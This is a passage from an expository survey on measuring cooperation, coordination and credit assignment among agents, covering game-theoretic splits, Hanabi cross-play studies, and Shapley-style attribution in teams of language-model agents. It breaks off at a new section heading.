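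Kalai and Kalai also derive a fair division from the split. They add each player's highest payoff in the common part to the amount that player can guarantee in the zero-sum part. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 3 + 0 for each player. In their own example, two hot-dog vendors choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Acting separately, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. They could earn $680 in total if the first went to the beach and the second to the airport. The common part is therefore worth $340 to each, and the first vendor can guarantee a gain of $100 at the second's expense in the zero-sum part, so the fair division is $440 and $240. To reach it, the first vendor pays the second $160 for going to the airport.

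This division assumes that the players can make binding agreements and pay each other, but separating the common part of a game from the competitive part only requires payoffs in the same unit. The choice of unit can still determine the result. If the payoff is the probability of winning and a draw counts as half a win, the common part of every two-player game is always 0.5, so the players in chess, for example, have no common interest. If the two sides in a strategy game also care about how many of their cities survive, the game may have a large common part.

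Kalai and Kalai (2010) note that the split extends straightforwardly to three or more players if everyone is given the average payoff and deviations from it are treated as the zero-sum part. In the conquest game the average is always 1/3, so the entire game falls into the zero-sum part. A's deviation is 0.4 − 0.33 = 0.07, whether A and C are allied against B or A merely profits from the war between B and C. The split therefore cannot detect when two players cooperate within the zero-sum part to exploit the third. This problem doesn't arise with two players, because any gain in the zero-sum part comes at the expense of the only opponent.

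The fair division is harder to extend because zero-sum games with more than two players have no simple equivalent of the amount a player can guarantee. *On the difficulty of extending the coco value* (2019) proves that the five axioms behind the division contradict one another for more than two players when a mild condition on dummy players is added. Kohlberg and Neyman's value uses different axioms, works for any number of players, and agrees with the fair division for two. It still gives each player only one score, which doesn't identify the rivals whose losses produced it.

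### Helpers and counters in team battle games

In games such as *Dota 2* and *League of Legends*, two teams of five fight each other, and each player controls a character called a hero. Some heroes work well together, and some are especially effective against particular opponents, which players call countering. These games produce millions of match records, so researchers have tried to estimate both effects from the results alone. An early attempt, *Modeling Game Avatar Synergy and Opposition through Embedding* (2018), represented each hero by a list of numbers that captured both.

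Gu, Liu and colleagues, in *NeuralAC* (2021), fitted separate terms for teammates and opponents. Their model gives team A a score of

S(A) = Σ wᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼ f(i, j) + Σ bᵢₖ g(i, k).

The first sum is over the individual ability w of each hero on the team. The second is over pairs of teammates, and f measures how well heroes i and j work together. In the third, g measures how effective hero i is against an opposing hero k. Small neural networks calculate f and g from lists of numbers that the model learns for each hero, including separate lists for strengths and weaknesses. The weights a and b let some pairs matter more than others. Team A's estimated chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−(S(A) − S(B)))).

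The data came from about 2.9 million matches: two sets from *Dota 2*, one from a single-lane mode of *League of Legends*, and one from *Teamfight Tactics*, in which players assemble teams that then fight on their own. Matchmaking systems usually pair players of similar skill, so Gu and colleagues treated the heroes as the components and ignored who was playing them. They used 80% of the matches for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. The table shows the percentage of test matches in which each version predicted the winner:

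| Terms in the model | *Dota 2*, 2015 | *Dota 2*, 2018 | *League of Legends* | *Teamfight Tactics* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual abilities only | 59.6 | 57.8 | 59.7 | 69.4 |
| No terms for opponents | 60.5 | 58.4 | 61.2 | 70.0 |
| No terms for teammates | 60.9 | 59.5 | 61.1 | 72.2 |
| Full model | 61.6 | 60.1 | 62.1 | 72.8 |

The first row is a separate, older model of individual ability. The full model also beat every other method that Gu and colleagues tried, including one with terms for teammates. With between 58,000 and 80,000 test matches per dataset, a difference of one percentage point is unlikely to be due to chance. But the full model improves on individual abilities by only 2 to 3.5 points, and it still gets nearly 40% of the five-a-side matches wrong, because knowing which heroes are present leaves out most of what decides a match.

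Leaving out the opponent terms reduced accuracy by 2.8 points in *Teamfight Tactics*, compared with 0.6 for the teammate terms. These drops measure how much each kind of term improves prediction after the rest of the model has adjusted to its absence, not whether competition matters more than cooperation in the game. For example, a pair of heroes that helps every team equally could be vital to winning without helping to predict the winner.

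Many of the fitted scores make sense to players. In *Dota 2*, Juggernaut and Faceless Void, who deal heavy damage at close range, score highly with Lion and Rubick, who can stun an enemy long enough for a teammate to reach it. Juggernaut and Faceless Void score poorly with each other because they fill the same role. Zeus and Lion, who rely on magic, score poorly against Pudge, who resists it.

In one match that Gu and colleagues examine, the winning team's scores were 0.53 for individual abilities, 1.99 for teammates and 3.56 for opponents. The losing team's were 0.55, 2.03 and 2.25. The totals differ by about 1.25, which gives the winning team an estimated 78% chance of victory. Without the opponent terms, the estimate would have been just under 50%, so the model's prediction depends almost entirely on counters.

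Only differences between scores carry information, so these totals do not measure how much cooperation and competition contributed. Adding the same number to every teammate score would raise both five-hero teams equally and leave every prediction unchanged, and the same is true of the opponent scores. The model also forces both kinds of score to be zero or higher, so it cannot directly represent two teammates who get in each other's way. It has to account for the harm by lowering their individual abilities, which makes them look weaker in every other team as well.

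The model can only compare one hero with another that might have taken its place. It can't measure what would happen if the hero were missing, because the five-a-side data contain no teams of four. The comparison can also mislead, because players usually choose their heroes with some knowledge of their teammates and opponents. Suppose that a pair of heroes has no special synergy, but half the teams that choose it are groups of friends who practise together and win 60% of their matches. If the other half win 50%, the pair wins 55% overall, and the heroes' scores may include the effect of the friends' practice.

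Gu and colleagues also discarded *Dota 2* matches shorter than 15 minutes and *League of Legends* matches shorter than 8 minutes. This removes abandoned games, but it may also remove quick defeats in which one team's heroes completely counter the other's.

This difficulty is greater in real sport. *Player-Team Heterogeneous Interaction Graph Transformer for Soccer Outcome Prediction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) models interactions between footballers and teams to predict results. A manager picks the line-up with the opponent in mind and may rest a star against a weak team, so if the team wins less often when the star plays, that might be only because those matches are harder.

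Random assignment would remove this bias. The single-lane mode of *League of Legends* normally assigns heroes largely at random, so scores from that mode are more reliable estimates of the effect of swapping one hero for another. A game company could go further by choosing a removal protocol and having computer-controlled teams play the same match-ups with and without a particular hero.

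## Coordination or ability: replacing a partner instead of removing it

Removing a player takes away both its ability and the fit between its choices and those of its teammates. A football team may collapse without its goalkeeper because the goalkeeper was excellent, or because the defenders had learned to rely on that goalkeeper's habits. Replacing the goalkeeper with an equally good stranger keeps most of the team's ability but loses most of the fit. The drop in results that remains after the replacement is an estimate of the coordination effect, the part of a joint outcome that depends on how well the agents' choices fit together, beyond each agent's own ability.

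Researchers have often made this kind of replacement in Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. Together they try to play the cards of five colours in ascending order, for a maximum of 25 points. The game ends early if they make three wrong plays. A player can use a turn to give a hint, which identifies all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Hints are scarce, so good teams give them extra meanings. A hint about blue cards, for example, could also mean "play your newest card".

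### Partners from another training run

Hanabi programs usually learn by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself and they develop conventions together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested what happens when agents from separate training runs meet, which is known as cross-play. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods and recorded the average scores:

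| Training method | With its own partner | With partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good when agents play with their own partners. With strangers, agents trained by plain self-play score about a tenth as much, even though those strangers do just as well with their own partners. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took this to mean "play your second card".

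Other-Play, introduced by Hu and colleagues, prevents many such conventions by shuffling the colour names separately for each agent in every training game. A hint about blue cannot acquire a secret meaning if the partner sees those cards as red or green. A simpler example is a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, but a stranger cannot know which, and two people choosing among the nine at random would score 0.11 on average. Agents trained with Other-Play choose the tenth lever because it is the only one that a stranger can identify.

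The card-prediction method also trains agents to judge whether a card is safe to play or discard. It improved cross-play more than Other-Play did, perhaps because it encourages agents to act on what the hints literally reveal.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with each of two bots. The players averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play bot and 9.15 with a leading self-play bot. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training, but doing well with those partners did not guarantee that it would do well with people.

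### How unfamiliar is a stranger?

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) distinguishes tests of zero-shot coordination, where an agent's unfamiliar partners learned with the same algorithm, from tests of ad hoc teamplay, where they may have learned in any way. The challenge provides Hanabi bots trained on more than 100,000 human games, which researchers can use in place of human partners.

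Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, examined the first kind of test in Yokai, another cooperative card game. They wrote 22 versions of the same Other-Play training program, with different network designs and settings, and discarded the 11 whose agents did poorly even with their own partners. The remaining agents scored about as well with partners from different versions (4.85 points on average) as with partners from other runs of the same version (4.89).

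A different learning method or a different set of conventions matters much more. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested two-player Hanabi agents with four kinds of partner. The Will-Hanabi bot in the last column is a hobbyists' program that follows conventions popular among experienced players.

| Agent | Own partner | Other runs | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
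|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with more random choices | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by that program | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The agents in the second row learned with an incentive to keep their choices varied. They lose almost no points with partners from other runs, but more than half their points with the bots trained on human games. Those bots score 23.80 with each other, so their lack of ability is unlikely to explain the drop. An analyst who used only partners from other runs would conclude that coordination hardly mattered to these agents.

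For the next two rows, a language model spent up to two hours writing, testing and revising a program, which then played without the model's help. These programs score lower with their own partners but do much better with unfamiliar ones. The last row combines the two approaches by training a neural network through self-play while encouraging it to choose the same moves as the program. This network scores higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than that bot does with a copy of itself (21.05), so a capable but unfamiliar partner can contribute more than a familiar one.

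More capable models do not always coordinate better. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), one language model sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off to tell another model which it is. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first model can instead remove a wall to show the animal, which guarantees 5 points. Since the models have not agreed on what the light means, removing the wall is the best choice. Gemini 3 Pro usually treated "on" as "cat", while GPT-5.2 could take it to mean "dog", and each described its reading as natural. Two much smaller models removed the wall. Results were mixed among newer models, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

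Chirra and colleagues found that the goal given to a model makes a large difference. When asked for programs that would score well with their own partners, more capable models produced higher scores but also larger losses with strangers. More capable models also produced programs that worked better with strangers when that was the goal.

### The two-by-two design

A drop in score after a swap can have causes other than lost conventions. The stranger may be slightly weaker than the partner it replaced, or it may lead the game into situations that the remaining agent rarely met in training. Repeating the swap with weak partners, such as early versions of the skilled partners saved before they had learned any conventions, can help measure these other effects.

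| Partner | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Loss from the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| Weak | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The weak partners had no conventions to lose, so their 2-point loss must have another cause. If the able stranger brings the same additional cost, the coordination effect is the difference between the two differences:

(24 − 15) − (8 − 6) = 7.

Replacing the able partner with one that acts at random might lose over 20 points, but most of that loss would be due to missing ability. The arithmetic is the same as for the interaction between the knight and the healer, except that the two components are now the ability and familiarity of a single partner.

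No Hanabi study seems to have filled in all four cells, but the scores of the Claude programs allow a similar calculation. Giving the model a description of the conventions raised its programs' scores with the Will-Hanabi bot by 5.38 points, from 14.87 to 20.25. It also raised their scores with their own partners by 1.26 points, perhaps because the description contained good general advice. The difference between the two gains, about 4.1 points with a standard error of roughly 1, is an estimate of how much the improved fit with the bot added. Because this comparison changes the agent's conventions and keeps the bot the same, it doesn't require two equally able partners.

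By contrast, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, changed a player's ability and its familiarity with its teammates at the same time. Hanabi teams of only the language model o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, and teams of only the stronger Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9. Replacing one o4-mini player with Grok-3-mini gave scores in between. In five-player games, the newcomer took only a fifth of the turns but raised the score by about 1.7 points. The gain from its ability evidently outweighed any loss from poorer coordination, but the experiment does not measure that loss separately. Ramesh and colleagues regard the result as preliminary because it involves only one pair of models.

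### Can ability be matched?

The design depends above all on measuring a partner's ability separately from its fit with a team. A self-play score can't do this, because it includes the benefit of conventions the agent shares with its copies. An average over many partners is better, but it depends on who those partners are. The self-play agents with more random choices would score very well with partners from other runs and very badly with copies of the Will-Hanabi bot. Testing each agent alone, on positions where the hints already given determine which card is safe to play, could measure part of its ability without requiring it to guess what a partner meant.

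Testing every pairing makes exact matching less important. Suppose A scores 24 with a copy of itself, B scores 16 with a copy of itself, and A and B score 12 together. If each agent added a fixed amount, 12 for A and 8 for B, the mixed pair would score 20. B's lower ability therefore cannot explain the missing 8 points. Wolski and colleagues use the same comparison, the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score, to judge whether agents are compatible.

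In Hanabi, one careless player can use up all three permitted mistakes and ruin a game that the other is playing perfectly. A mixed pair could then score well below the average of the two players' self-play scores even if both followed identical conventions, so it is still worth choosing partners of similar ability.

The scoring rule can also distort the difference between the differences. Scores cannot fall below zero, so a familiar weak pair that scores 8 can lose at most 8 points, while an able pair can lose 24. This may make the coordination effect look too large. Chirra and colleagues give no points for a game that ends in three mistakes, while Hu and colleagues let their human players keep the points they had earned. The same games could therefore yield different coordination effects under the two rules.

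The weak partners may also have some conventions already, in which case subtracting their loss removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. Partners who start as strangers may learn to coordinate as they play. Chirra and colleagues tested programs in Overcooked V2, a cooking game in which some kitchens require partners to agree on signals during play. In one such kitchen, standard self-play agents scored 145 with their own partners and −81 with strangers, whereas programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 and 172. An analyst should therefore report results for early and late play separately when partners can adapt to each other.

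### Effects that pass through other agents

Swapping a partner measures how well agents fit together over whole games. For single decisions, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, developed a measure of how much a decision's effect depends on how other agents respond. They tested it in the sepsis simulation, where an AI recommends treatments and a clinician can overrule it.

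Suppose that the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died. To find out how much a recommendation of E would have helped through the clinician's responses, the method compares three versions of events:

1. The AI recommends E, and both the AI and the clinician then respond as they normally would.
2. The AI recommends C, and everything happens as it did.
3. The AI recommends C and repeats all its later recommendations from version 2, but the clinician makes the decisions from version 1.

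The clinician-specific effect is the chance of success in version 3 minus the chance in version 2. If the treatment failed in version 2, that second number is zero.

The researchers simulated 100 failed treatments at each of several levels of trust, where more trust means that the clinician overrules the AI less often. They looked for alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's alternatives that met this threshold had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In those cases, the AI's recommendation would have mattered largely because it changed what the clinician did. When the clinician always followed the AI, the effect correctly fell to zero, but an older method based on only two versions of events still gave a positive effect.

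To simulate what would have happened, the method also assumes that the possible results of each event can be put in order, and that a higher random draw never leads to a lower result, whatever the agents did. In a simpler simulation where the correct order was known, using a wrong one could cause large errors, but the sepsis results changed little under five other randomly chosen orders.

The later decomposition by Triantafyllou and colleagues, which divided the effect of giving the patient drugs instead of ventilation, follows the formula

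total effect = effect through agents − reverse effect through the environment.

The reverse effect is measured by starting from the version in which the patient receives the drugs and undoing only their influence on the patient's condition. This lowers the chance of success from 0.82 to about 0.37, a change of −0.45, and subtracting that change adds 0.45 to the total. If the environment's part were measured in the forward direction instead, with all later decisions left as they were, the two parts would not generally sum to the total, because they interact.

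Shapley values then divide the agents' part between the AI and the clinician. The AI's later responses account for 26.5% of the total effect and the clinician's for 19.1%. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's responses should bear only the remaining 73.5% of the blame.

Another of their experiments shows that a coordinator that acts only by giving instructions can score zero even when the other agents depend on it. A language model tells two robots which objects to collect and where to deliver them. When the researchers made one robot pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the language model changed its instructions and sent the robot to the green delivery point. Yet the method gave the robot all the credit for the agents' responses and the language model none, because the robot's recorded moves already reflect the new instruction,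 so adding the instruction itself changes nothing.

An effect that passes through another agent may not reflect good coordination, since that agent may respond badly or respond to everyone in the same way. To test whether the clinician's response depends on experience with this particular AI, an analyst could substitute an equally skilled clinician who is new to it and measure the effect again.

### Does the Intended Cooperation Value measure intention?

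*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Intended Cooperation Value, a score that can be calculated without information about rewards. The paper starts from the idea that a helpful agent gives its teammates more useful options, for example by opening a locked door. But the main version of the score is higher when an agent makes its teammates more certain about what to do.

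The method applies the agents' chosen actions one at a time, in random order. After each action, it checks how the choices of the agents still waiting would change in the new situation. An agent's certainty is

log(number of possible actions) − entropy of its policy,

where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. If a teammate is equally likely to move in any of four directions, its certainty is 0. If a door then opens and the probabilities become 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, its certainty rises to about 0.64 bits, and the agent that opened the door receives that amount as credit. The final score averages these changes over the whole game. Another version gives credit for making agents more likely to choose the same actions in each other's position.

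In a foraging game, all the agents had to surround one apple and pick it up together. When one agent moved next to an apple, its teammates became more certain where to go, and their expected reward rose. Over 500 games, the agents generally made one another more certain but reduced the number of useful actions available. The score therefore identified helpful behaviour in this game, but it did not do so by measuring an increase in options.

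The results were different in a game of tag. As predators approached, the prey's expected reward fell, but the prey became more certain what to do, presumably because it had to flee. The predators therefore received a positive certainty score even though they made the prey's situation worse. Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge that greater certainty can reflect either a helpful or a harmful contribution. In simulated football, neither teammates nor opponents had a noticeable average effect on the certainty of the player with the ball.

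The certainty score also does not depend on why an agent acted. The calculation uses the action and the other agents' policies, so an agent that opens a door by accident gets the same credit as one that opens it to let a teammate through. "Intended" in the name refers to an action's expected influence on teammates whose own moves the method has not yet applied.

Testing for intention would require changing what the teammate needs. Suppose the key to the door lies slightly off the first agent's route. An analyst could run the game once with the teammate trapped behind the door and once with the teammate already at its destination. An agent that makes the detour only in the first case is responding to the teammate's need, whereas one that always collects the key may just have learned a fixed route. Both would get the same credit for freeing the trapped teammate.

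Certainty also doesn't show that two agents understand each other. The Hanabi agent that hinted "discard your first card" may have made its partner very confident about playing the second one. That hint would then score well on the Intended Cooperation Value, even though it led to the wrong move.

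## Teams of language models

Replacing an agent is unusually easy in a team of language models. Each agent is a model that receives a prompt (written instructions that give it a role), some tools, and messages from its teammates. A developer can give the role to a different model by changing one setting, or keep the model and rewrite the prompt. The other agents can also respond to a missing teammate without being retrained. Developers have a financial reason to find out which agents matter, because every agent uses tokens, the word fragments that companies charge for.

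Probably the most systematic comparison is by Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*. The first version, from May 2026, covered three benchmarks and three ways of altering an agent, and the revised version covers four of each. The paper defines an agent's score by three choices: the outcome, the intervention, and the weights given to different combinations of agents. If u(T) is the outcome after the analyst has altered the agents in the set T, the score of agent i is

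φ(i) = Σ w(T) × [ u(T ∪ {i}) − u(T) ],

where the sum runs over every set T that does not contain i. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the empty set, and the Shapley value spreads it over sets of every size. Because T lists the altered agents and not those left in place, the signs are the reverse of those for the knight and the healer. A negative score under deletion means that the team needs the agent, and a positive score means that the intervention helps.

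### The teams

| Benchmark | Task | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | Craft items in a game based on *Minecraft* | Recipe scout, inventory mover, smelter, crafter, validator |
| WorkBench | Carry out office requests | Calendar coordinator, project manager, analytics analyst, two customer-and-email generalists |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Answer research questions from about 100,000 documents | Candidate finder, biography checker, relationship and event checker, answer writer |
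| LiveCodeBench | Solve programming-contest problems | Planner, coder, tester, reviewer |

The workers communicated in one of four ways:

- Independent: each worker attempts the whole task alone.
- Centralised: an additional agent, the orchestrator, divides up the task, instructs the workers and writes the final answer. The workers cannot message each other.
- Decentralised: there is no orchestrator, and the workers share their findings after each round until enough of them agree.
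- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the workers, who also see each other's findings.

The teams therefore had four to six agents, few enough to test every coalition. In the main experiments, every agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the outcome was the share of tasks completed. For each benchmark, Lu and colleagues used 100 tasks to score the agents, another 100 to improve their prompts, and 200 more to test the effect of acting on the scores.

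### Deleting an agent, replacing its model, rewriting its prompt

Of the agents' Shapley values, 91% were negative, meaning that deleting the agent lowered the success rate. The orchestrator had the most negative value in every team that included one, between −0.16 and −0.34. In the programming teams without an orchestrator, the coder's values were −0.62 and −0.64, because no other agent could edit the program.

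Replacing an agent's model with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B had a median effect size of 0.012, compared with 0.026 for deleting the agent, and 46% of the scores were positive. For orchestrators, the scores ranged from −0.04 to +0.03, so the teams needed an orchestrator but did about as well with GPT-OSS-120B in that role as with GPT-5.4. Replacing the coder's model, however, lowered success under all four structures.

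The researchers used an automated program to revise the agents' prompts after practice tasks. The coder's prompt grew from a few lines to a long list of procedures, checks and advice about particular contest problems. Across all the agents, 61% of the scores were positive, but the coder's gain was only 0.02 to 0.03. An agent the team cannot do without may have little room for improvement.

Deletion scores can therefore be a poor way to decide whose prompt to rewrite. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses them this way in a stock-trading team, rewriting the prompt of the agent with the lowest Shapley value. When Lu and colleagues applied the method to their own teams and rewrote one prompt, average success was 44.2%. When they instead chose the agent by the measured effect of rewriting its prompt, average success was 48.0% with leave-one-out and 49.1% with Shapley values.

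Part of that advantage is built in, because the analyst has to rewrite and test every prompt before choosing one, whereas deletion scores identify an agent before any rewriting. The extra work can still be worthwhile, since using all the new prompts is not always best. On PlanCraft, three new prompts gave a success rate of 44.2%, while a full set gave 41.5% and used a third more tokens.

Replacement scores depend heavily on the substitute. In another PlanCraft experiment, the original agents ran on Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and the substitutes were five smaller open models. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, took almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it was much like deleting the agent. Three versions of Qwen3 performed similarly, although the largest had four times as many parameters as the smallest. Token use usually rose when GPT-OSS-120B replaced GPT-5.4, but fell with the working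 substitutes in the Gemini teams.

### Imagining an agent's absence

Rerunning a team for every coalition is expensive, so some researchers use language models to estimate the result. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) proposed this for teams that debate an answer, in *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection*. After the debate, the agents answer once more while ignoring one participant. Lu and colleagues instead gave the record of a finished run to a separate model, the judge, and asked whether the team would still have succeeded without certain agents. On BrowseComp-Plus, judging every coalition cost an average of $5.49 per communication structure, compared with about $1,417 for removing the agents and rerunning the team.

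The judges predicted the effects of real deletions poorly, as measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and falls below zero when predicting the same average for every coalition would have been more accurate. In centralised PlanCraft teams, the four judges had R² values between −11.9 and −39.5. Every judge also had a negative R² in the centralised WorkBench and LiveCodeBench teams. BrowseComp-Plus was the exception, with positive values for two of the four judges.

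The judges were better at ranking coalitions than at predicting their success rates. In the same centralised PlanCraft teams, the rank correlation between imagined and real removal was between 0.67 and 0.80. Even separate rounds of real removal on PlanCraft correlated with each other at only 0.76 to 0.86. Most of the large errors were overestimates. Coalitions in the centralised and hybrid teams completed only 11% to 15% of tasks on average, and more elaborate judging procedures overestimated this by more than 40 percentage points. In hybrid PlanCraft teams, the basic judges' rankings also had almost no correlation with those from real removal (−0.08 to 0.14).

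The optimism probably arises because the record still contains the missing agent's influence. A judge told to ignore the orchestrator can see workers making good progress, but they may have made it only because the orchestrator told them what to do. Deleting the healer from the record of a finished game while leaving the knight's moves unchanged creates the same problem. The results from the programming teams fit this explanation. When the agents worked independently, the judges correctly predicted that coalitions without the coder would fail, and R² was between 0.79 and 0.96. When the agents communicated, the judges greatly overestimated those coalitions' chances of success.

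GPT-5.4, the stronger judge, had a lower R² than the smaller GPT-5-mini under all four PlanCraft structures. The errors also affected the choice of which agent to remove. Deleting the agent that the judge considered most dispensable lowered success in 11 of 16 teams, whereas deleting the one identified by real deletions maintained or improved it in 12.

*Agent That Matters*, a related paper with a very similar title, also reports that imagined removal was not a faithful substitute for real removal, and that it used significantly more tokens. The paper tested MetaGPT, a system whose agents play employees of a software company. Real removal showed that the team could not succeed without its product manager, while its quality-assurance engineer added little or even made the results worse.

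### When one removal per agent is enough

In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, the rank correlation between leave-one-out effects and Shapley values averaged 0.66 for model replacements and 0.82 for deletions. Leave-one-out used between 2.2 and 11.9 times fewer tokens than the Shapley calculation. The reduction was smallest for deletions on LiveCodeBench, probably because leave-one-out tests nearly complete teams, which use many tokens, while many of the additional coalitions in a Shapley calculation contain only one or two agents.

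An indispensable agent makes leave-one-out scores and Shapley values agree more closely. If every coalition without the orchestrator fails, the orchestrator ranks first on both measures. The other agents can then contribute only when the orchestrator is present, and it is always present when leave-one-out tests them. To measure this effect, the researchers recalculated the Shapley values with the indispensable agent always in place. The correlation between the two measures across the remaining agents fell by an average of 0.11.

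Leave-one-out effects and Shapley values can disagree on WorkBench because its two customer-and-email generalists have the same role and tools. Like the two healers, each can cover for the other, so removing either one can have almost no effect even though both have positive Shapley values. Under deletion, the correlation between the two measures was 0.50 for independent WorkBench teams and 0.10 for decentralised ones.

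The duplicate role can explain only part of this result, because Lu and colleagues found leave-one-out effects near zero for most agents, including specialists whose tools no teammate had. Chance may account for some of the disagreement. The decentralised team completed only about 20% of its test tasks, and a success rate of 20% measured on 100 tasks has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Removing a specialist that handles a fraction of the tasks may change the success rate by less than that, which would make the specialist's place in the ranking largely random.

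The choice of measure made little difference when the researchers altered agents one after another in order of their scores. Average success across all the steps was 0.004 lower with leave-one-out than with Shapley values, compared with a typical average of 0.38. However, this test understates the difference between measures because the average includes the original team and the fully altered team, which are the same for every ranking.

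It also says little about the danger of deleting several agents at once based on their scores. If both generalists have effects near zero, a developer might delete both and leave no agent able to send an email. Equal Shapley values would not show that one of them is spare, either. It is safer to delete one agent and measure the smaller team again before considering another deletion. On WorkBench, removing the most dispensable agent raised success by 3.5 percentage points and cut token use by 26.5%, but deleting more agents made the team substantially worse than the original.

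### Teams that cannot run

Some coalitions cannot produce a result. A chess engine cannot score a board without a king, for example, and a trading team needs an agent to place orders. Xia and colleagues give every such coalition a value of zero. Their trading team has three analysts that study news, prices and company accounts; three agents that turn the analyses into optimistic, pessimistic and neutral outlooks; and one trader. A coalition can run only if it contains the trader and at least one agent from each of the other groups, so only 49 of the 128 coalitions need testing. By also reusing the agents' earlier outputs, the researchers reduced the number of language model calls from 448 to 73.

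Zero is a reasonable value for a team that has lost its trader, but it is much less suitable for judging how well the trader works. Suppose that every coalition able to run has a value of 1, so that nobody's skill makes any difference. The trader then earns credit whenever it is added after at least one analyst and one outlook agent, which happens in 9/14 of all orders. Its Shapley value is 0.64, and each of the other six agents gets 0.06. The trader scores more than ten times as much as an analyst purely because of how the agents are connected.

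The rule can also make the trader look like the worst agent. Xia and colleagues measure success by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of the returns. The ratio is negative when the team does worse than the safe investment, so a team that cannot trade outscores one that trades badly. Between January and March 2025, the version of the team with fixed prompts lost 42% on Nvidia shares, with a Sharpe ratio of −2.78. If every coalition able to run had had that ratio, the trader's Shapley value would have been −1.79 and each other agent's −0.17. HiveMind would then have rewritten the trader's prompt, even if the analysts had caused the losses.

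HiveMind earned higher returns than the team with fixed prompts on all four stocks, in both a rising and a falling market. But Xia and colleagues did not compare it with a system that rewrites the prompt of a randomly chosen agent, so the improvement doesn't show that the scores identified the right agent.

Lu and colleagues found direct evidence that deleting an agent measures the combined effect of its work and its position in the team. Deleting an orchestrator badly hurt the team, but giving its job to another capable model changed almost nothing. The quality of the orchestrator's work still mattered. In additional experiments with weaker substitutes, teams coped with more replacements when the orchestrator kept its original model.

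### Owen values and Myerson's graph-based value

Two extensions of the Shapley value account for a team's structure. The Owen value, introduced by Guillermo Owen in 1977, divides the agents into groups. The groups arrive in random order, and all members of one group arrive before any member of the next. In the trading example, the natural groups are the analysts, the outlook agents and the trader. The team needs all three groups, so the last to arrive receives the full value of 1, and each group receives 1/3 on average. The trader's score falls from 0.64 to 0.33, while each other agent's score rises from 0.06 to 0.11.

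This treats the other agents less harshly, but each agent's credit then depends on how the analyst groups the agents instead of how they are connected. The trader gets a third of the team's value however well or badly it trades. Similarly, if an orchestrator forms one group and the workers another, and neither group can achieve anything alone, the orchestrator always gets half.

Lu and colleagues measured how evenly credit was distributed among agents, on a scale from 0 (one agent has all the credit) to 1 (every agent has the same amount). When they deleted agents from centralised BrowseComp-Plus teams, evenness was 0.63 with Shapley values and 0.86 with Owen values. In centralised programming teams it stayed at 0.48, probably because the coder is as indispensable among the workers as the orchestrator is to the whole team.

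Roger Myerson's graph-based value depends on who can communicate with whom, and is separate from his value for games with externalities, also from 1977. If a coalition splits into parts that cannot reach each other, its worth is the sum of what the parts can achieve separately. The Shapley formula then divides the credit. For example, two workers who can communicate only through an orchestrator get no credit for joint work in a coalition that excludes the orchestrator.

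The Myerson value doesn't help with teams that cannot run. Without the orchestrator, each worker in a centralised team forms a separate part, but those parts already have a value of zero, so splitting them up changes nothing. Lu and colleagues found that Myerson and Shapley values coincided when they deleted agents from centralised teams. The two values also coincide in the trading example, where every coalition that can run is already connected. They can differ when the analyst replaces models or rewrites prompts, because the workers can still function whether or not the orchestrator has been altered.

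It is more useful to measure the workers and the orchestrator separately. The analyst can delete workers while keeping the orchestrator in place, then measure the orchestrator by replacing its model or prompt. The two sets of scores measure different things and do not add up to the team's success rate, but neither depends on the value given to a team that cannot run.

### Accuracy and ethics in a medical team

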